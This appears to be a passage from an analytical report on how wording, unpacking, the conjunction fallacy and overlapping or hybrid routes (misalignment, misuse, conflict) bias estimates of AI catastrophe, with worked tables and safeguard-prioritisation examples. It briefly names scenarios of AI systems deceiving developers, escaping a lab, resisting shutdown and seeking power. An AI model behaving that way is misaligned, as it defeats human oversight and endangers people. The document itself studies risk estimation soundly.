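People who answer every question themselves can notice when their estimates for the parts don't match their estimate for the whole. We can't tell from the 2022 tournament whether superforecasters noticed a mismatch, because the gap between their estimates for the named causes and their total estimate has too many possible explanations.

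Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with fever and a headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

### When a list has no effect, or lowers the estimate

Later experiments showed that the effect depends on what the list contains. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference, while listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The original version of support theory can't explain this. Sloman and colleagues suggested that people think about the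 listed examples instead of the ones they would have thought of themselves. Someone who reads "a disease" probably thinks of cancer and heart disease, which kill far more people than cirrhosis.

In four experiments with 1,115 participants, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found that people gave higher estimates overall when a question listed varied examples rather than similar ones. In one question, participants estimated how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Another version replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki. In a pilot with 86 people, the average estimate for questions with no examples fell between the averages for the two kinds of list.

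A survey question about AI catastrophe could have the same problem. If its examples were a system that deceives its developers, one that escapes from a laboratory and one that resists shutdown, respondents might think mainly about misalignment, even if the question ended with "or any other cause". A list containing a takeover, a terrorist attack and a war would probably lead them to consider a wider range of causes. Adding a scenario that combines several causes could raise or lower the total probability they give, depending on whether they found it more or less convincing than the dangers they would otherwise have thought of.

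Separate estimates of the parts can also add up to too little. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which people's estimates for a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to less than 100%. Because the total can be too high or too low, analysts have no standard correction to apply to a table of AI risks.

Putting a number on each part can change how readers see the total. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then rated the likelihood of infection on an unnumbered slider, scored from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56.2 when the text named one kind of flea and 61.1 when it named seven. It was 47.9 when the text also gave a small percentage for each of the seven, which together added up to 58%. In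 another experiment, participants judged a drug less likely to cause headaches when a second cause added 0.001 percentage points to a stated risk of 70%.

The participants already knew the total, so these experiments apply to people reading risk figures, not to those producing them. They suggest that a long table with many tiny rows, such as Ord's, could worry readers less than its total of 1 in 6 alone. Adding a small hybrid term might even make the overall danger seem smaller.

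### The conjunction fallacy

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Someone who judges "A and B" more probable than A, or more probable than B, commits the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982, psychologists tested for the fallacy at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, which could also happen without an invasion, but its average estimate was more than three times as high.

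The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations. A break is hard to picture without a reason, and people may judge how probable it is by how easily they can picture it or how coherent the story is.

This is a particular danger with hybrid catastrophes, because people usually describe them as stories. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) begins with a story of a great-power war in the 2030s that is fought with biological and nuclear weapons, is made worse by automated weapons systems, and kills at least 600 million people. Such a war must be less likely than a great-power war of any kind in the 2030s, but a reader may find the full story easier to believe.

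People can be right to judge a hybrid catastrophe more likely than a catastrophe through a single route, because the lesser failures that a hybrid requires may be much more common than catastrophes. The experiments on the conjunction fallacy are therefore a reason to check the numbers behind a hybrid scenario rather than dismiss it.

Leaving a hybrid unlisted lowers estimates, while describing one vividly raises them. In the earlier worked example, where the true total was 8.75%, a respondent who never thought of the hybrid would answer 7.85%. One who gave it 3% after reading a gripping account would answer 10.85%. A reader couldn't tell from the answer alone which mistake, if either, the respondent had made.

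### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of changing a question about extinction comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described the survey in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute recruited several hundred people online and asked them about the extinction risks covered in the tournament. It then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities and requesting answers as odds instead of percentages.

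| Median estimate for 2100 | Percentages, no examples | Odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The AI median was 40% of the overall median in the first round and 50% in the second. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these people seem to have had a steadier sense of AI's share of the danger than of the danger's absolute size. Subtracting risks given in one format from a total given in another would produce a meaningless interaction term.

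The institute introduced the odds format and the examples together, so this comparison can't show which one caused the drop. People were also answering for the second time, and may have taken the new material as a hint that their earlier answers were too high. To separate the effects of format and examples, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, with percentages or odds and with or without examples.

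A follow-up suggests that the examples affected people's answers. The institute removed the least likely examples and found that several people chose the lowest number shown. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, so their answers are weak evidence that they believed any particular probability. The follow-up doesn't rule out that the odds format also had an effect.

It also doesn't make 5% the more trustworthy answer, because percentages can push people towards numbers that are too high, since everyday percentages are rarely below 1%. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

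Examples can also improve an estimate. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger said the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is one person's guess, but it shows how researchers can test different ways of asking on events whose frequency they know. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment of this kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. Karger warned that those results might not hold up.

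### Experts and unprecedented events

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the change of format on experts or superforecasters. The change would probably affect them less, because many of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. But even a far smaller effect would matter. Lowering the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by a factor of only ten would give 0.038%, a much bigger change than most corrections for overlap would make.

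Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the other effects. The doctors were judging the kind of case they treat, and the analysts in Istanbul made forecasts for a living. In another experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches were given a fictional missing-person case. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person had left it. The most relevant evidence about AI is the AI Impacts survey, where respondents gave higher answers to the narrower loss-of-control question than to the broader one.

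These studies are better evidence that experts' answers depend on wording than of how large the effect would be for AI catastrophe. They also don't show which wording gives more accurate answers. A list may remind people of real dangers they had forgotten, or it may make minor dangers seem important. Redelmeier and colleagues could compare the heart-attack estimates with published survival rates, and found that all four were too high, but nobody has such rates for AI catastrophes.

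Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think that even experienced professionals need preparation before judging existential risks. They propose exercises in simulated worlds, where people could practise with probabilities below 1% and learn to tell systems that correct disturbances from systems in which one failure leads to the next. The second skill matters most for interactions, because a forecaster who confuses the two kinds of system could get even the direction of an effect wrong.

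A conditional question can reveal whether a forecaster believes in a particular interaction. In the institute's collaboration between AI sceptics and worried experts, one of the worried group's leading cruxes was whether at least two major powers would declare war and fight for at least a year by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the answer would sharply change the group's estimates of AI risk, perhaps because its members expected a war to speed up investment in AI. When asked about war, they evidently believed that it affects AI risk, but it is less clear whether their original totals allowed for it. Researchers could find out by asking half of a group for the total before the questions about war and the other half afterwards. If the totals differed, at least some people had probably not taken war fully into account until asked about it.

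## How far the omitted terms could move the published figures

Nobody has measured the interactions that estimates leave out, but simple calculations show how large they would have to be to change a published figure much, and which estimates they would change most.

### Overlap between routes

Suppose misalignment, misuse and conflict each have the same overall probability of causing a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe then ranges from the probability for a single cause, if all three catastrophes would always happen together, to three times that, if no two would ever happen in the same future.

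| Illustrative risk from each route | Never in the same future | Independent | Always in the same futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2.97% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 27.1% | 10% |
| 25% | 75% | 57.8% | 25% |

If the routes are independent, adding the three risks overstates the total by 0.03 percentage points at 1% each and by 17 points at 25% each. The error grows quickly because the chance that two equally likely, independent catastrophes both happen is the square of the risk of each, which is 0.01% for any pair in the top row and 6.25% for any pair in the bottom row.

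Chance overlap therefore has little effect on the sum when the estimates are low, but counting one scenario under several headings can inflate the sum at any level of risk. If all three estimates describe the same scenario, the sum is three times the actual risk, whether that risk is 1% or 25%, and with more estimates it could be too high by a larger factor.

### A common cause

Suppose that every route to catastrophe requires the same condition, such as the arrival of very capable AI, and that this condition has a 50% chance of being met. If it is met, each route has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others.

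Each route then has an overall risk of 25%, as in the bottom row of the table above, but half of all futures are safe. In the other half, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 87.5%. The total risk is therefore 0.5 × 87.5% = 43.75%, about 14 percentage points below the 57.8% that the independence formula gives.

More generally, if each route has an overall risk p and the condition has a probability q, the total is:

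q × [1 − (1 − p/q)³]

| Illustrative risk from each route | Independent | Condition 50% likely | Condition 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 2.94% | 2.90% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 24.4% | 21.1% |
| 25% | 57.8% | 43.75% | 29.9% |

The effect is again tiny for small risks, unless the condition is itself rare.

Forecasters have estimated how one common cause, the speed of AI progress, affects the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. For illustration, if these medians were one person's beliefs, and slow and rapid progress were equally likely and the only possibilities, that person's total risk estimate would be 6%.

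If three routes contribute equally to the risk in each scenario and are independent within that scenario, each has an overall risk of 2.06%. Ignoring the common cause and treating the routes as independent overall gives a total of 6.06%, which is only 0.06 percentage points too high, even though rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely.

For risks of this size, misjudging the probability of rapid progress causes a much larger error than ignoring the correlation that rapid progress creates between them. Raising that probability from 25% to 75% would raise the total from 4% to 8%.

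### A shared cause inside a chain of premises

When catastrophe requires every premise in a chain to be true, a cause that several premises share usually raises the product of their probabilities. Carlsmith gave 40% each to two premises that a race between states could affect. Premise 3 is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. Premise 5 is that AI systems' power-seeking grows until it disempowers almost everyone.

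A race could connect them by leaving less time both for making systems safe and for stopping the ones that aren't.

In the illustration below, a race makes both premises much more likely, but each still averages 40%.

| Illustrative input or result | Racing world | Other worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this kind of world | 30% | 70% | – |
| Premise 3 | 70% | 27.1% | 40% |
| Premise 5 | 70% | 27.1% | 40% |
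| Both premises | 49% | 7.4% | 19.9% |

Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16% for the two premises together, compared with 19.9% in the table. The probabilities of the other four premises multiply to 32.1%, so using the table's figure raises the estimate of existential catastrophe from 5.1% to 6.4%.

The estimate for premise 5 should already include this increase, because it is supposed to assume that premise 3 is true. In this example, learning that premise 3 is true raises the chance of a racing world from 30% to 52.5%. A forecaster who took that into account would give premise 5 about 50% instead of 40%, and the ordinary product would be 6.4%. If Carlsmith's 40% already allows for the race, 5.1% needs no correction. The extra 1.3 points are the error from estimating premise 5 without considering what premise 3 implies about the world.

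The error could be larger if the race affected more premises. If it also raised the probability of premise 4, that deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage, to 80% in racing worlds, while the average across all worlds stayed at 65%, the product would be 7.3%. A link between premises 3 and 5 alone could raise the product to at most 12.8%, if both were true in exactly the same worlds.

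A shared cause can also lower the product. Carlsmith notes that well-known nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that frightening AI failures might lead to bans that seem out of the question today. In a hypothetical case, AI systems fail early and visibly in 30% of worlds. In those worlds, premise 3 has a 70% chance of being true because safety is clearly difficult, but premise 5 has only a 20% chance because governments respond. If each premise still averages 40% across all worlds, the product falls to 4.3%.

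### What it takes for hybrids to double an estimate

Overlap and common causes change how separate risks combine. Hybrid catastrophes can add futures that the separate estimates leave out altogether.

The added risk is the chance that two partial failures coincide, multiplied by the chance that catastrophe follows if they do. The next table uses illustrative values for both probabilities. The first covers only futures in which no single route has already caused a catastrophe, so the result can be added directly to an estimate that excludes hybrids.

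| Chance that partial failures coincide | 3% chance that catastrophe follows | 10% chance | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 3% | 0.09 points | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 0.3 points | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| 30% | 0.9 points | 3 points | 9 points | 15 points |

The earlier two-route example, with its hybrid term of 0.9 points, corresponds to a 3% chance of coincidence and a 30% chance of catastrophe.

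To double an estimate, the hybrid term has to be as large as the estimate. The following table gives the chance of coincidence this would require.

| Illustrative chance that catastrophe follows | To double 1% | To double 5% | To double 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | Impossible |
| 30% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 40% |

Fairly modest assumptions about how often misalignment, misuse and conflict coincide, and how often that leads to catastrophe, would double a 1% estimate. A 20% estimate leaves at most 80% of futures in which a hybrid catastrophe could add to the total, so doubling it would require at least a quarter of the coincidences to end in catastrophe.

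Partial AI failures may well be common. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

But two failures in the same half-century may not coincide. A communications outage makes a nuclear alert more dangerous only if it happens during the alert. Suppose, for illustration, that the 62% is the chance of a single AI-driven event at a random time, and that nuclear powers spend 5% of the period in serious crises. The chance that the event happens during a crisis is then 62% × 5%, or 3.1%. If the 62% were instead the chance of five such events at unrelated times, the chance that at least one happened during a crisis would be about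 14%.

Combining that 14% with a 30% chance of catastrophe would be a mistake, because an accident that kills 50 people would rarely turn a crisis into a global disaster. Counting mild failures will produce more coincidences, but a smaller share of them will end in catastrophe. Counting only severe failures has the opposite effect.

The size of the hybrid term also depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the failures coincide in 3% of futures and 30% of those cases lead to a full-scale nuclear war. If the war counts as a catastrophe, the hybrid term is 0.9 percentage points. If only an existential catastrophe counts, the term is 0.018 points, given Ord's estimate that such a war has a 2% chance of causing one. Hybrids of this kind could therefore change an estimate of mass deaths substantially while barely changing an estimate of existential catastrophe.

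A single total, such as the tournament's figure for AI extinction, already covers most catastrophes that combine misalignment, misuse or conflict, so raising it would be justified only if the forecasters had overlooked them.

The effect of an interaction can also change as risk rises. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an uncalibrated risk score between 0 and 1 in which factors can reinforce one another. They warn that a positive interaction inside the formula doesn't guarantee a positive effect on the result. Suppose either of two factors alone raises the score from 0.01 to 0.05, and both together raise it to 0.38. The combined increase is more than four times the sum of the separate increases. With the same coefficients but a starting score of 0.5, either factor alone raises the score to 0.84, and both raise it to 0.98. The combined increase is now smaller than the sum of the separate ones,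 because the score is already close to its maximum. A model fitted to low-risk conditions could therefore be misleading about high-risk ones.

### When preventing one route makes another worse

*Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. As an illustration, a 5% risk from misalignment and an independent 3% risk from misuse give a total risk of 7.85%. Solving alignment would lower the total to 3% if the risk from misuse stayed the same. If the resulting reliable AI systems raised the risk from misuse to 6%, the total would fall only to 6%, a reduction of 1.85 percentage points instead of 4.85.

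Solving alignment would increase the total risk only if it raised the risk from misuse above 7.85%, about 2.6 times its original level. No published evidence shows an effect of that size. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends combining alignment with measures that also guard against misuse, including more robust safeguards, methods for controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance.

The effect could also be favourable. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that people might use aligned AGI to help reduce the other dangers on its list. If this cut the misuse risk from 3% to 2%, solving alignment would reduce the total risk by 5.85 percentage points. The published figures are therefore consistent with very different benefits from solving alignment.

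### The shifts compared with disagreement between forecasters

Most of these changes are small compared with the differences between people's estimates. Each ratio in the table below is the higher figure divided by the lower one.

| Comparison | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-route example, without and with hybrids | 7.85% | 8.75% | 1.1 |
| Carlsmith's chain, without and with the shared cause | 5.1% | 6.4% | 1.2 |
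| Three routes at 25%, with a common cause and independent | 43.75% | 57.8% | 1.3 |
| Three routes at 1%, always and never in the same futures | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AI extinction by 2100, superforecasters and AI experts | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Ord's AI estimate, a factor of 3 lower and higher | 3.3% | 30% | 9 |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, sceptics and concerned experts | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

The eightfold gap comes from the 2022 tournament, which 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) summarises. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between people with opposing views. Ord's margin, which Aird quotes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, is one person's uncertainty about his own judgement. A reader of Aird's essay pointed out that rounding to the nearest power of ten can produce an error of at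 most about a factor of 3.

Recent personal estimates also vary widely. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three estimates of the risk of human extinction:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, without a deadline in the statement that Klainerman cites.
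- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The third estimate excludes two of the main ways people might respond to the danger, and the estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. Disagreement about AI therefore doesn't explain all of the difference between 10% and 70%.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers for a single total probability of catastrophe. According to Kauk's analysis, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. An omitted term of one or two points would be undetectable in any individual's answer.

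The omission could still matter to the average, because individual overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out when many people answer, but an omission that everyone shares does not. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 points. If all the researchers had overlooked the same 1.3 points of risk, their mean would be too low by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error. Surveying more people in the same way would not correct this.

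A fixed addition also raises low estimates by a much larger factor than high ones. If the sceptics and the concerned experts in the last row had both omitted a hybrid term of 0.9 percentage points, adding it would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 1.02% and the concerned experts' from 20% to 20.9%. The ratio between the estimates would fall from 167 to about 20. The two groups probably wouldn't agree on the term, though, since someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe by itself may have similar reasons to doubt that it would turn a crisis into one. The question both groups answered also required extinction or an extremely long-lasting collapse, which few wars would cause.

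### Why the missing terms matter for choosing safeguards

Policymakers usually want to know how much a safeguard would reduce the total. Including hybrids can change that reduction a lot even when it hardly changes the total. In the two-route example, including them raises the total by about a tenth, from 7.85% to 8.75%. But it raises the benefit of eliminating the conflict route by about a third, from 2.85 to 3.75 percentage points, because eliminating that route also prevents every hybrid that needs a military crisis.

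Hybrids can change the order of priorities without changing the total or the published figures. The illustration below compares two sets of beliefs. For simplicity, it assumes that no future contains more than one catastrophe, and that blocking a route prevents every catastrophe that needs it without making any other more likely.

| Illustrative risk or result | Without hybrids | With hybrids |
|---|---|---|
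| Misalignment alone | 4% | 2.5% |
| Misuse alone | 3% | 2% |
| Conflict alone | 1% | 1% |
| Misalignment and conflict together | 0% | 1.5% |
| Misuse and conflict together | 0% | 1% |
| **Total** | **8%** | **8%** |
| Reduction from blocking misalignment | 4 points | 4 points |
| Reduction from blocking misuse | 3 points | 3 points |
| Reduction from blocking conflict | 1 point | 3.5 points |
| **Sum of the reductions** | **8 points** | **10.5 points** |

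Suppose an attribution rule credits each hybrid to misalignment or misuse and never to conflict. Both columns then produce the same published figures of 4% for misalignment, 3% for misuse and 1% for conflict. Conflict ranks last in these figures, but if the second column is correct, blocking conflict would prevent more catastrophes than blocking misuse.

The reductions in the second column overlap, as the contributions of Ord's risk factors do, so they add up to more than the total. Solving misalignment removes 4 points on its own, but only another 2.5 once conflict is prevented.

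Asking for the main cause, as Kauk did, would not reveal the difference, because misalignment would be a reasonable choice in both columns.

Independent routes have the opposite effect. With three independent risks of 25%, blocking one reduces the total from 57.8% to 43.75%, or about 14 points. The reductions from blocking each route separately add up to about 42 points, less than the 57.8% total, because in some futures another route would still cause a catastrophe. If the three risks depend on a condition with a 50% chance of being met, as in the earlier example, the total is 43.75%. Blocking one route then reduces it by only 6.25 points, while preventing the condition would reduce it to zero.

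People find such problems difficult even without hybrids. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters. The participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce its probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that at least one disaster would happen.

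The chance of surviving all the disasters is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so the value of reducing one risk depends on the others. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the overall chance 3.6% rather than 3.2%. Ord noted that these effects are slight when all the risks are low.

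Elga and colleagues found that participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. These errors persisted in a second experiment, where some participants also saw how many times greater the chance of avoiding each disaster would be if it got the full budget. The 2,072 participants counted across the two experiments were members of the public, so policymakers might do better.

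Elga and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers complete plans to compare, each with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of separate projects. This advice suits hybrids even better than the independent risks in their experiments. With the hybrids in the table above, the possible plans leave these risks:

| Routes blocked | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Misalignment | 4% |
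| Conflict | 4.5% |
| Misuse | 5% |
| Misalignment and conflict | 2% |
| Misuse and conflict | 2.5% |
| Misalignment and misuse | 1% |

Misalignment and misuse are the best pair of routes to block, because blocking them also prevents both kinds of hybrid and leaves only the 1% risk from conflict alone. A planner who ranked the routes by the benefit of blocking each one individually would choose misalignment and conflict instead, which would leave twice as much risk.
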